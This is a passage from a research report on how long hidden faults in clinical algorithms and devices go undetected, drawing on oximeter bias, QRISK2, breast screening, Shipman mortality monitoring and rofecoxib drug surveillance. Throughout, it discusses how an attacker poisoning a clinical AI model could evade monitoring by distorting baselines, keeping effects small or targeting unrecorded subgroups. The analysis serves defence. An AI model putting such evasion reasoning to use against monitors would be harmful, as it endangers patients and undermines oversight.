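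An attacker would also gain an advantage by poisoning a model before release, because most of these monitors take their baseline from the early part of the same data, and the poisoning would distort it. Roy and colleagues used the first eight updates as a baseline, and Feng and colleagues used the first 200 surgical patients. The simulated delays are more relevant to a fault introduced in a later update, as in Abtahi and colleagues' radiology scenario. Even then, an insider who can alter training labels may also be able to alter the diagnoses the hospital uses for monitoring.

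## Subgroup failures in clinical tools already in use, and how long they lasted

In simulations, alarms mostly sounded after a few thousand patients, but real faults have lasted for years. The closest evidence on real delays comes from five accidental failures, which involved a bedside sensor, a score for allocating extra care, a kidney formula, a heart-risk calculator and a screening programme's invitation system. Where both times are known, the time until someone noticed the fault was very different from the time until anyone acted on it.

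### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin, measures how much of each the finger absorbs, and converts the difference into a percentage. Manufacturers calibrate this conversion on volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so if most of the volunteers have light skin, the device can give readings that are too high for people with dark skin. Doctors can check any reading against a blood sample from an artery.

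In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Tobin and Jubran (2022) write that they noticed racial bias in pulse oximeters a few years after the devices came into use in the 1980s. In 1990 they published a study of patients on ventilators, in which an oximeter reading of 92 per cent meant a safe oxygen level in 91.7 per cent of White patients but in only half of Black patients. They urged manufacturers to collect data from Black patients and recalibrate the devices. Cecil and colleagues had already reported in 1987 that oximeters were less accurate in patients with darker skin, according to *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on biased devices in the COVID-19 pandemic.

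Tobin and Jubran knew of no oximeter manufacturer that had tried to adjust its algorithm in the 31 years after their recommendation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but Sleep Review reports that only 25 per cent of the clearance summaries since then mention such testing.

The problem drew wide attention only after August 2020, when the *Boston Review* published an article about racial bias in the pulse oximeter. Michael Sjoding, a doctor, read it and decided with colleagues to compare oximeter readings with blood samples systematically, according to the Salem Reporter. They used tens of thousands of oxygen measurements from the University of Michigan and other health centres, and published the results that December. According to the University of Washington's summary, when the oximeter read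 92 to 96 per cent, the blood sample showed an oxygen level below 88 per cent in 12 per cent of measurements from Black patients at Michigan and 4 per cent of those from White patients. In the data from several hospitals, the figures were 17 and 6 per cent.

The study took about four months from the article to publication because the hospitals already had the data. The fault had almost no outcome lag, since the blood sample gives the true value soon after the reading. By the formula used earlier for missed cancers, about 56 paired readings from Black patients would distinguish a rate of 12 per cent from one of 4 per cent. An exact calculation gives a somewhat higher number, still under a hundred. A busy intensive care unit could collect that many in weeks, although repeated readings from the same patient would count for less. The decades of delay therefore had little to do with statistics.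 Hospitals had the readings, the blood results and often the patient's race, but did not routinely combine them.

The problem may have been easy to dismiss because the average error was small. In Tobin and Jubran's patients, oximeter readings differed from the true value by an average of about 2 percentage points in White patients and more than 3 in Black patients. The readings also varied more widely in Black patients, and together these differences meant that many more Black patients were below the safe oxygen level without a warning. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that 30 of 44 studies reported more overestimation in darker skin. The overestimation was often small, and its clinical importance was hard to judge.

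Evidence that pulse oximeters' inaccuracy harmed patients is weaker than evidence of the inaccuracy itself. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that the problem extends beyond intensive care, with more hidden low oxygen in Black patients on general wards of US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019. But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* judged the studies too few and too varied for firm conclusions about its effect on patients. A hospital that monitored only deaths or complications by race might have found nothing definite, whereas comparing oximeter readings with blood samples would have revealed the fault.

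The FDA is still working on its response. Its *Pulse Oximeters* page lists a safety warning in 2021, expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and draft guidance on testing in January 2025. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising the guidance was among the agency's second-tier priorities. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, still describe the bias as present in commercially available devices. At least one manufacturer, Medtronic, has FDA clearance for a processor it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

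### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose which patients should get extra support. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that one widely deployed score rated Black patients as lower-risk than White patients who were just as ill. Roy and colleagues explain that the score used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had historically received less care, so they had cost less and received scores that made them appear healthier.

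Outcome monitoring would have missed this failure if it had also used cost as a stand-in for illness. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one has had less treatment and will cost $5,000 next year instead of $8,000. A score that predicts both costs correctly would count as accurate for both patients. Breaking the results down by race would not reveal the problem, because the scores would still be checked against cost. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

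The corrupted validation labels in Kulkarni and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment cause the same problem. A hospital can avoid it only by checking the model against something the developer did not use to train it. The risk score had its fault from its first use, but Roy and colleagues do not say when that was, so the case does not show how long the fault lasted.

### A race adjustment in plain sight

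The race-based kidney formula, which Abtahi and colleagues cite as a precedent, was a deliberate choice. Doctors used it to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and it gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same result. Because a higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, some Black patients reached the threshold for transplant evaluation later.

The adjustment was never hidden, so there is no detection delay to measure. The case does show that a disparity can persist when the people who might object to it consider it sound medicine. An attacker who produced a similar disparity could benefit from the same assumption.

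### A heart-risk calculator that misread patients' records

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs use it to help decide whom to offer statins. Many used a version that was built into SystmOne, TPP's patient records system, and took its inputs from the patient's record. From 2009, this version gave some patients the wrong score.

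Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports the company's explanation that the tool lacked some clinical codes before TPP integrated it, and that TPP then made mistakes when it matched QRISK2's diagnosis codes to the different set in SystmOne. For example, if the code for a condition that raises heart risk had no match, the calculator could treat patients with the condition as if they didn't have it. The errors affected about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices, or around 260,000 in all.

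The fault affected patients because of how someone had coded their medical history, which makes it the closest of the five to a backdoor with a hidden trigger. These patients had no obvious demographic feature in common, so sorting scores by age, sex or ethnicity would probably have revealed little. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that the errors went in both directions, so they would partly have cancelled out in any average.

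Most of the errors were small. Geddes explains in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, that the main danger was to patients whose score fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. The threshold for statins was 20 per cent until 2014 and 10 per cent after that. Under the later threshold, a patient with a true risk of 11 per cent and a score of 9 per cent might not have been offered statins.

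Counting heart attacks and strokes would have been a very slow way to find this fault. Suppose a practice had 100 affected patients, each with a true ten-year risk of 12 per cent but a score of 8 per cent. The practice would see four more heart attacks and strokes than expected over ten years, which no GP would notice. Across all 2,600 practices the excess would be about 1,000 a year, but an analyst would see it only by grouping patients according to the faulty codes, which would require already knowing which codes were faulty.

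A software check could have been much quicker. Geddes notes that the score was correct when a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details by hand, and that the online version had no fault. Comparing the calculator's scores with the online version's for a varied sample of patients would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

The official accounts credit TPP with identifying the errors in April 2016, but don't explain what prompted the company to look. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* suggests someone had doubts earlier, because GP leaders told the magazine that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months. On 29 April, TPP alerted GPs and gave them lists of affected patients, but the lists covered only those scored since October 2015. TPP later said some of the problems dated from 2009.

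TPP disabled the calculator in May on the MHRA's instructions, and the MHRA announced on 9 June that the fault was fixed. Correcting patients' treatment took longer. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices received £6.50 for each affected patient whose record they reviewed, and had until 31 October 2017, 18 months after the first alert, to start any treatment the patients needed.

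### The missed breast screening invitations

England's breast screening programme invites women for a mammogram every three years from about age 50 to about 70. On 2 May 2018, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that since 2009 an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation. Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* recounts that Hunt blamed a "computer algorithm failure" and said that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. The algorithm belonged to AgeX, a trial of screening women slightly younger and older than the usual range.

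Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) rejected most of this account. Since the late 1980s, the programme had selected women by year of birth and sent each her last invitation in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70. A woman invited before her birthday in the year she turned 68 would therefore have her last mammogram at 67. In November 2013, a new national specification required units to keep inviting women every 36 months until they reached 71. The review concluded that the people who wrote the specification had misunderstood how the programme worked, and that nobody had changed the computer systems to match it. The health minister's statement to Parliament, *Independent Breast Screening Review* (Brine, 2018), accepted that the upper age limit had been ambiguous since 1988.

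Hunt's figure of 450,000 was an upper limit that included women who had died or moved away. The estimate fell as investigators learned more, to 174,000 in June 2018 and then to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019). The review argued that most of these women had not missed an invitation they were due, because the programme had followed its usual practice. It found around 5,000 who were due an invitation under the old rules and did not get one. Staff had made errors in two unwieldy computer systems, and some units had let the gap between screenings grow. The Jersey Evening Post also reported a figure of up to 67,000 women from the review, presumably those who missed an invitation only by the standard of the 2013 document.

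Official bodies still disagreed about what had happened. On the same day in December, Public Health England, which supported the programme, published its *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018), which describes a "system failure" to offer over 120,000 women their final screen. The review, however, considered that there had been no incident if the 2013 document had not changed policy or created a new entitlement.

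The problem went undetected for either nine years or just over four, depending on which account is right. Investigators first counted from 2009, partly because AgeX began that year and they suspected its algorithm. The mismatch itself dates from November 2013.

Staff at the City, Sandwell and Walsall screening unit came close to finding the mismatch earlier, in March 2017, when they noticed that the algorithm used a woman's year of birth but not her month, and was dropping some women before they turned 71. The unit asked the supplier, Hitachi, to change it. Hitachi checked and correctly replied that the algorithm was working as designed. The national investigation began separately, after a new computer system in 2016 let officials see invitations nationwide for the first time. Public Health England dates its request for the decisive data to October 2017, while the review describes a request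 in December. The results arrived in January 2018, officials declared an incident that month, and Hunt announced it in May.

The review explains why routine performance reports could not have revealed the problem. The main national measure was the share of eligible women aged 50 to 70 who had been screened in the past three years, but its definition didn't specify whether "70" meant up to a woman's 70th birthday or the day before her 71st. The women who missed an invitation at that age were also too few to affect the annual figures. Public Health England says the programme invites more than 2.5 million women a year, so the 5,000 missed invitations over nine years would be about 0.02 per cent of the total.

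Tracking cancer outcomes would not have helped much either. The review notes a lack of evidence on how well screening works in women over 70, so an analyst could not have known how many extra late diagnoses to expect. Investigators found the 5,000 only because they were examining the records of women affected by the larger alarm.

That alarm also caused harm. The review surveyed the women officials had contacted, and a substantial number of the 2,496 who replied said they had felt let down, anxious or angry. Many had believed, wrongly in most cases, that they had missed a mammogram because of a computer error.

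### The observed intervals

The table separates the time until someone noticed each fault from the time until someone acted. Breast screening has two rows because the 5,000 missed invitations had a different cause from the mismatch over age.

| Fault | Time until someone noticed | Time from notice to action | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pulse oximeters** read too high in darker skin | A few years, from the 1980s to a published report in 1987 | 26 years to the FDA's advice on testing, 34 years to its public warning | Doctors' suspicions and research studies |
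| **Cost-based risk score** underrated Black patients' needs | Start undated; reported in 2019 | Undated | Research study |
| **Kidney formula** adjusted for race | None, since the adjustment was public | Decades, until 2022 | It was never hidden |
| **QRISK2 in SystmOne** misread some patients' codes | About 7 years, from 2009 to April 2016 | About a month to switch it off, under two months to repair it | The supplier identified it; how is unclear |
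| **Breast screening**, mismatch over the final age | 3 years 4 months for one unit, 4 years 2 months nationally | Under 4 months from the national finding to catch-up invitations | Staff noticed, then a national data check |
| **Breast screening**, about 5,000 invitations missed through errors | Up to 9 years | Catch-up offers had already begun | Review of records after the larger alarm |

Doctors noticed the fault in pulse oximeters quickly, but the response took decades. Oximeters came from many manufacturers with secret algorithms, and researchers disagreed about how much the error mattered to patients. The QRISK2 fault went unnoticed for seven years and then ended within weeks. One company controlled the faulty calculator and could switch it off, and comparison with a correct version put the error beyond dispute.

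A poisoned model could follow either pattern. If a hospital found a clear fault in a single vendor's product, it could switch the product off as quickly as TPP did. But if the model's errors resembled a disparity that doctors already expected, as in Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer case, early reports might have as little effect as the 1990 oximeter study. Patients would then remain at risk for much longer than the detection delay.

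Routine outcome monitoring did not find any of these faults, but there is no sign that anyone was monitoring the relevant outcomes separately for the affected groups. Such monitoring would probably have found the oximeter fault within weeks. For the risk score, it would have needed a better outcome than cost. For QRISK2 and the breast screening invitations, a direct check of the software or the records was far more promising. The intervals are therefore evidence of how long faults last without stratified monitoring, but they can't show how much sooner it would have found them.

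In all three cases with known dates, the hidden fault went unnoticed for longer than the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues estimate for a poisoned radiology model. The delays are broadly in line with the estimates of more than a year for other attacks. But three cases are too few to support an average, and publicity affects which faults have a documented history. Faults that nobody has found are missing, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Most faults that a supplier found and quietly corrected within days are also missing, because they rarely lead to a national inquiry, and their absence has the opposite effect. Official reports of device problems cover some of these smaller faults, but those reports are also incomplete.

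### Machine-learning models and deliberate attacks

The cases with known dates involve a sensor, a coding error and a set of invitation rules. None involves a model that learned from scans or records, as a poisoned model would. With the coding error and the invitation rules, an engineer could read the instructions and see what was wrong. A neural network's learned behaviour isn't written as instructions an engineer can read, so the same fault might take longer to confirm.

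Subgroup failures with known dates are harder to find for deployed machine-learning models. Roy and colleagues list three published examples of subgroup gaps in "deployed clinical AI". One is the cost-based score, but another is the pulse oximeter, which is not a machine-learning model, and the third concerns chest X-ray classifiers tested on the public datasets CheXpert and MIMIC rather than in clinical use. They also describe a sepsis model that is among the most widely used prediction tools in US hospitals. Outside researchers found that it missed a large share of sepsis cases at the recommended alert threshold and performed substantially worse than its developer had reported. Although this failure affected patients in general, it still took an independent study to establish it.

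None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a deployed clinical model, so they don't show how long one would last before detection. Abtahi and colleagues call their eight scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and say that the fabricated patient visits have no precedent. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because investigators who found one might well record it as bias or a software error.

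## Evidence from surveillance of doctors and drugs

Apparently nobody was monitoring the right outcomes when the accidental failures occurred. Researchers in two older fields have estimated how long it takes to detect a problem when someone is monitoring the right outcomes. In one field, they count deaths among each doctor's patients, partly to detect doctors who murder patients. In the other, they search health records for side effects of new drugs.

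### Whether the death figures could have exposed Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, murdered patients from 1975 until his arrest in 1998. Most were older women, and he typically killed them at home with an injection of diamorphine. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that the public inquiry counted 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones.

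They also report a calculation that Shipman was "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. By then he had already killed about 64 people. The calculation comes from *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003), which applied a method closely related to the CUSUM chart to records of Shipman's older patients from 1979 onwards. The paper gives two possible dates for the alarm, 1985 and 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group.

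The 12-year gap for the same murders shows how much the choice of which deaths to count matters. Most of Shipman's victims died at home, so a count of home deaths includes most of the murders and few other deaths. A count of all his patients' deaths also includes many natural deaths in hospital. An official review in 2001 used the narrower count, comparing the death certificates Shipman signed for deaths at home or in his practice with those signed by other local GPs. It estimated 224 excess deaths among people aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom the inquiry later confirmed.

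The 1985 date is theoretical because nobody had death rates for individual GPs' patients at the time. It also comes from testing one doctor already known to be guilty. A real monitoring system would have had to cover some 27,000 GPs in England and Wales without flagging large numbers of innocent ones.

The inquiry asked Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London to test whether this was feasible. In 2003 they published results for 1,009 GPs, using records that began in 1993. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team set an alarm threshold that allowed for wide ordinary variation. Thirty-three doctors, including Shipman, still exceeded it. At a stricter setting, 12 did. Shipman was not the most extreme of the 33, although he murdered at least 142 people in the period.

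Aylin's team estimated that seven years of monitoring would have an 82 to 97 per cent chance, depending on the threshold, of detecting a GP who killed ten patients a year. The GP could have killed 70 people by then. In 2004, UK patients began registering with practices instead of individual GPs. Monitoring whole practices would have only a 41 to 75 per cent chance of detecting the same GP, because the other doctors' patients dilute the excess in deaths.

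### Three years of monitoring instead of seven

A monitor might not have seven years. Researchers in Scotland found that only 40 per cent of practices had exactly the same GPs after three years, and a murderer who knew about the monitoring could move before the evidence built up. In 2008 they published a simulation of three years' monitoring in 75 practices of 5,400 patients each. They added five or ten murders a year to one practice and ran the simulation many times.

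On the Scottish death rates, a practice of that size has about 59 deaths a year, of which about 16 happen outside hospitals and other institutions. Ten murders at home would therefore raise total deaths by 17 per cent but home deaths by more than 60 per cent. The table shows how often the most sensitive CUSUM setting found the murderer:

| Murders per year | Counting deaths outside institutions | Counting all deaths |
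| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95 to 100% | 53 to 95% |
| 5 | 44 to 96% | 27 to 86% |

The lower figure in each range is for a practice with a fairly low natural death rate, and the higher for one with a fairly high rate. The chance of detection was above 50% in both practices only when there were ten murders a year. With a stricter alarm and a count of all deaths, that chance could fall below 50% even with ten murders a year.

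A murderer in a practice with few natural deaths can kill several people before its death figures look unusual. Similarly, an attack on Kulkarni and colleagues' chest X-ray model could raise the false-negative rate for patients under 20 without it looking unusual at first, because that rate started below average.

The sensitive setting was also impractical because it raised an alarm for 282 of 998 Scottish practices when applied to real records. Even the strictest CUSUM setting flagged 149. The researchers also tried a simpler chart that compares practices with one another over the same period. With very strict limits, this chart flagged only two practices, but its chance of detecting ten home murders a year fell as low as 23 per cent.

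These results are compatible with the calculation that Shipman could have been detected in 1985. That calculation used deaths recorded under one doctor's name, and the alarm came about seven years after the records began. It also did not have to keep false alarms rare across thousands of doctors. With only three years of data on a whole practice, the same method has much less evidence to use.

### Innocent doctors with many dying patients

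At the stricter setting, 11 doctors besides Shipman had triggered the alarm, and the inquiry asked local health authorities to investigate them. Five worked in West Sussex. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, confirmed that the five had far more patient deaths than expected, even after a finer adjustment for age and sex. Each had between 16 and 29 excess deaths in the year of the alarm, whereas the murderer in the simulations caused ten a year.

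Nursing homes probably explained the five GPs' high death rates. More than a third of their patients' deaths occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. The GPs with the largest share of nursing-home deaths also had the highest death rates, with a correlation of 0.95. Five doctors are too few for the correlation to prove much alone, but investigators elsewhere reached the same conclusion about other flagged GPs.

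Clearing the doctors required two experienced GPs to read the notes of 153 patients who had died. In 39 cases, neither reviewer would have been confident enough to issue the death certificate, and the patients' recorded histories often did not fit the certified cause of death. Billett and colleagues attributed this to incomplete notes, since nursing homes may have kept the missing details in their own files. They found no evidence of poor care but cautioned that a high death rate among nursing-home residents could itself reflect poor care in the homes.

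The registration database did not routinely record whether patients lived in a nursing home, so the monitor could not adjust for this. A hospital monitoring a clinical model could have the same problem if one group of patients has cancers that are unusually hard to see and no field in the record identifies the group. A sound model may then trigger repeated alarms, and staff who have traced several of them to difficult cases might dismiss a later alarm caused by a real fault.

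Monitoring whole hospitals has a better record, partly because far more patients die at a hospital than under one GP's care. Using data up to 1995, Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated that their method could have raised an alarm about children's heart surgery in Bristol after a national register for 1991 was published. The Imperial group runs a system that has checked 122 diagnoses and procedures every month at England's general hospitals since 2007. According to the group's own paper, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the system's alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care.

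### Side effects in linked health records

The strongest case for outcome surveillance comes from drug safety, and the standard example is the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). Merck began selling it in May 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

The usual warning system relies on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. It works poorly for heart attacks, which are common enough that few doctors would think to blame a painkiller. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined the World Health Organization's database of such reports in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The number linking rofecoxib to heart attacks passed the alarm threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Of the 2,422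 heart attacks eventually reported, 93 per cent had happened while the drug was still on sale.

Active surveillance does not depend on anyone suspecting the drug. Analysts link prescriptions to later diagnoses and regularly compare the number of heart attacks among the drug's users with the number expected, which they can estimate from people who take a similar drug. As with a CUSUM chart, the alarm limit has to allow for repeated testing.

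*Using health plan data to improve post-marketing safety* (Platt, 2007) showed how such surveillance would have worked for rofecoxib among 7 million members of US health plans. New users of rofecoxib had 1.79 times the risk of a heart attack compared with users of naproxen, an older painkiller. The signal came in month 34, after only 28 heart attacks among the new rofecoxib users. Platt estimated that with 100 million people under observation, the signal would have come in the second or third month. This estimate matches the result of dividing 34 months by 14, the ratio of the two populations, and doesn't allow for the time needed to collect the data.

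A broader test, *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), used records from nine health plans to look for five known side effects. Four produced a signal, 13 to 39 months after surveillance began. It also tested two drug-illness pairs with no known link, and neither raised a false alarm. Two pairs are too few to show how often a system that checked hundreds of drugs would raise false alarms.

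Other researchers have tested rofecoxib in different records:

| Records | Time to signal | Main reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US health plans, 7 million people | 34 months | Analysts already knew which side effect to look for |
| Databases in four European countries, 30 million people | Within about six months of the drug's first recorded use | No correction for differences between users and non-users |
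| UK general practice records | 2 or 3 years, depending on the method | Rising use of the drug can exaggerate the faster method's result |
| Danish health registers | 1.5 or 3.5 years, depending on the method | Two methods gave very different dates |
| Admissions to two Boston hospitals | 8 months | No record of which patients took the drug |

In their European study, Patadia and colleagues estimated that heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use in the third quarter of 2000, but the ratio later settled at around two. The early excess may therefore have come partly from the kind of people who first received the drug. They also say that getting access to the data could have taken another six months to a year.

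The UK figures come from *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), which also cites the Danish ones. Its faster method compares each patient's drug use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use some months earlier. This removes the effect of lasting differences between patients, such as genes. But the method can overstate the risk of a drug that is becoming more popular, because people are more likely to be taking it now than a few months ago, even if it is harmless. The estimated risk was nearly four times normal at two years, compared with less than twice normal over the full period.

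The Boston result is the least convincing, though it looks the most impressive. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) plotted monthly heart-attack admissions on a CUSUM chart, which crossed its threshold in January 2000, when admissions were 9 per cent above expected. By then rofecoxib had been on sale for eight months and celecoxib, a similar painkiller, for a year. If a prescription lasted about a month, the paper's national prescription totals imply that only around 1 per cent of Americans were taking either drug. Even if the drugs doubled these people's risk, and allowing for their being older than average, heart attacks would have risen by a few per cent at most. Most of the January rise must therefore have had another cause or been chance, which is plausible because the researchers had set the chart to give a false alarm about every 50 months. The sustained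 rise began in November 2000, 18 months after rofecoxib's launch.

Even millions of patients can be too few to detect an increase in a rarer illness. The Institute of Medicine's *Challenges for the FDA* (2007) discusses a meningitis vaccine that some doctors suspected of causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A surveillance network covering 7 million people had followed about 100,000 doses and found no cases. By Platt's figures, the follow-up amounted to 11,000 person-years, in which fewer than 0.2 cases would be expected without the vaccine. Even if the vaccine had increased the risk tenfold, fewer than two or three cases would have been expected. The United States has since built a much larger network, the FDA's Sentinel System, which held data on 178 million people by 2016.

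Earlier signals might not have ended the use of rofecoxib much sooner. In June 2000, Merck gave the FDA results of a large trial that showed more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen. The first interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. The label did not carry a warning until April 2002, and sales continued for more than two years after that.

### Which comparison fits a clinical model

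A model that one hospital trains and uses alone is like a single GP, because all the harm is in one place and the evidence grows slowly. A vendor's model used in 200 hospitals is more like a drug, because the hospitals can pool their results. Pooling multiplies the excess missed diagnoses by 200 but the random variation by only about 14, the square root of 200.

The comparison with drugs depends on recording who was exposed. Prescription records identify everyone who took rofecoxib, but an attacker's target group may not appear in any record.

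Suppose rofecoxib had raised heart attack risk by the same 79 per cent, but only in a twentieth of its users. The increase across all users would be about 4 per cent, and detecting it would require data on roughly 400 times as many heart attacks. With 100 million people under observation, detection would take around 80 years. It would take about four if analysts knew to count the affected twentieth separately.

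A poisoned model may have a much larger effect than a drug, which would make it quicker to detect. In the lung cancer example, poisoning tripled the subgroup's misses, from 10 to 30 per cent. But an attacker can choose a smaller effect to avoid detection, whereas nobody adjusts a drug's side effects for that purpose. In the Scottish simulation, a murderer in a practice with few natural deaths could cut the chance of detection from 95 to 44 per cent by killing five patients at home each year instead of ten.

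An attacker can also choose victims whose deaths are less likely to raise suspicion. In West Sussex, killings of nursing-home residents would have been harder to detect, because the database didn't show which patients lived in nursing homes and doctors already expected many of them to die.

Drug surveillance also has an advantage in timing, because patients usually reach hospital within hours of a heart attack. Almost all of the 34 months in the US data were therefore spent waiting for enough cases. Missed cancers would take a long time to show up in outcome data, so the drug results are a closer guide for models that detect pneumonia or sepsis than for models that detect cancer.

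Once someone suspects a problem, however, a model is much easier to investigate than a doctor or a drug. Billett and colleagues could not reconstruct what the GPs had seen, and a patient who took rofecoxib can't go back and take naproxen over the same years instead. But if a hospital has kept the scans, it can rerun them through the suspect model and through a different one. If one model misses cancers that the other finds, an unusual mix of patients can't be the reason, because both models saw the same scans. Both could still miss the same cancers if they learned from the same corrupted data.

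Updates could interrupt the monitoring of a model, much as moving to another practice would have interrupted the monitoring of a murderous GP. If a vendor released a new version every six months and the hospital started a new chart for each, a small group might never accumulate enough cases to reveal a fault. The hospital can avoid this by keeping one chart across versions and recording which version assessed each patient. Combining versions makes sense because a fault from poisoned training data is likely to survive an update that reuses the data.

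## What hospitals, manufacturers and regulators monitor

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report monitoring it in some way, but the main survey doesn't show how many count a model's errors separately for each patient group.

### What US hospitals report

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's information technology survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers for the US health department. The association invited the chief executive of every US hospital to take part and asked for answers from whoever knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 general hospitals replied, a response rate of 51 per cent. The researchers weighted the answers by features such as size and region to make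 up for the hospitals that didn't reply. Weighting can't correct the results if hospitals that do little monitoring were also less likely to answer.

Seventy-one per cent of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. The table shows what these users had done with data from their own hospital or health system:

| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | Didn't know |
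| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after implementation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

If the total includes the "don't know" answers, only about 5 per cent of hospitals said they had checked no model for bias. At four times as many hospitals, a senior IT person answered "don't know".

The questionnaire has one item for each type of check and none on how often hospitals check, which groups they compare or which outcomes they use as ground truth. Bias and monitoring are separate items, so a hospital that compared men with women once, before launch, and has since tracked only overall accuracy could answer yes to both. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many hospitals do stratified monitoring.

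The questionnaire's example of a bias check compares false positives between patients of different races. This is the wrong measure for a model poisoned to miss disease. Such a model labels more patients in the targeted group as healthy, so it will probably raise fewer false alarms there. A hospital that compared only false positives might conclude that the model works well for that group.

The survey also counts only models that display results in the electronic health record, including older statistical formulas and tools for billing and scheduling. A hospital could therefore answer "most models" mainly because of its administrative tools. A radiology model that shows its findings only in the image viewer might not count.

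Hospitals that belong to a larger system check their models more than independent hospitals do. Among system members, 62 per cent had checked all or most of their models for bias, and the same share monitored them after implementation. Among independent hospitals, the figures were 31 and 38 per cent. Independent hospitals are often small, so many would also struggle to collect enough cases to detect failures in a subgroup.

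A much-quoted lower figure comes from the previous year's survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that only 44 per cent of hospitals using these models had evaluated them for bias in 2023. The federal analysis of the same survey found that 44 per cent had checked all or most of their models, and 73 per cent had checked at least a few. McDill appears to use the stricter standard without saying so. By that standard, the share of hospitals checking for bias rose from 44 to 57 per cent in a year.

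All these figures are more than two years old, and they don't show what hospitals in other countries do.

### Where the 9 per cent figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure almost certainly comes from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024). They read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 of them, or 9 per cent, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance".

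The 9 per cent figure measures what companies disclosed in public summaries, and the share that actually monitor their products could be higher or lower. A summary mainly describes the evidence behind the FDA's decision, so a company could have a detailed monitoring plan that never appears there. A study mentioned in a summary might also be a single project rather than continuing surveillance. The preprint also contains at least one error, since it gives the share of devices with data on race or ethnicity as 3.6 per cent in its results and 14.5 per cent in its discussion.

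*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a predetermined change control plan in the summaries of 16.7 per cent of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Such a plan sets out in advance how a company may update a model and how it will test each update. This could help against an attacker who poisons retraining data if the tests cover the targeted group and use clean labels, but it doesn't commit the company to tracking patient outcomes.

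### Recalls and adverse-event reports

The FDA collects reports of possible harm from devices on the US market in a database called MAUDE. European regulators publish manufacturers' safety notices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both kinds of record for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found nothing for 826 of them. Companies had recalled 43, and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

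The 15-month median is counted from FDA authorisation, which may come well before a hospital first uses the device or a fault first appears, so it does not measure detection delay. It also leaves out devices that companies have yet to recall. Many devices in the study were only a year or two old, so late recalls are underrepresented. Of the 43 recalled products, 29 also combined software with hardware, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to a model.

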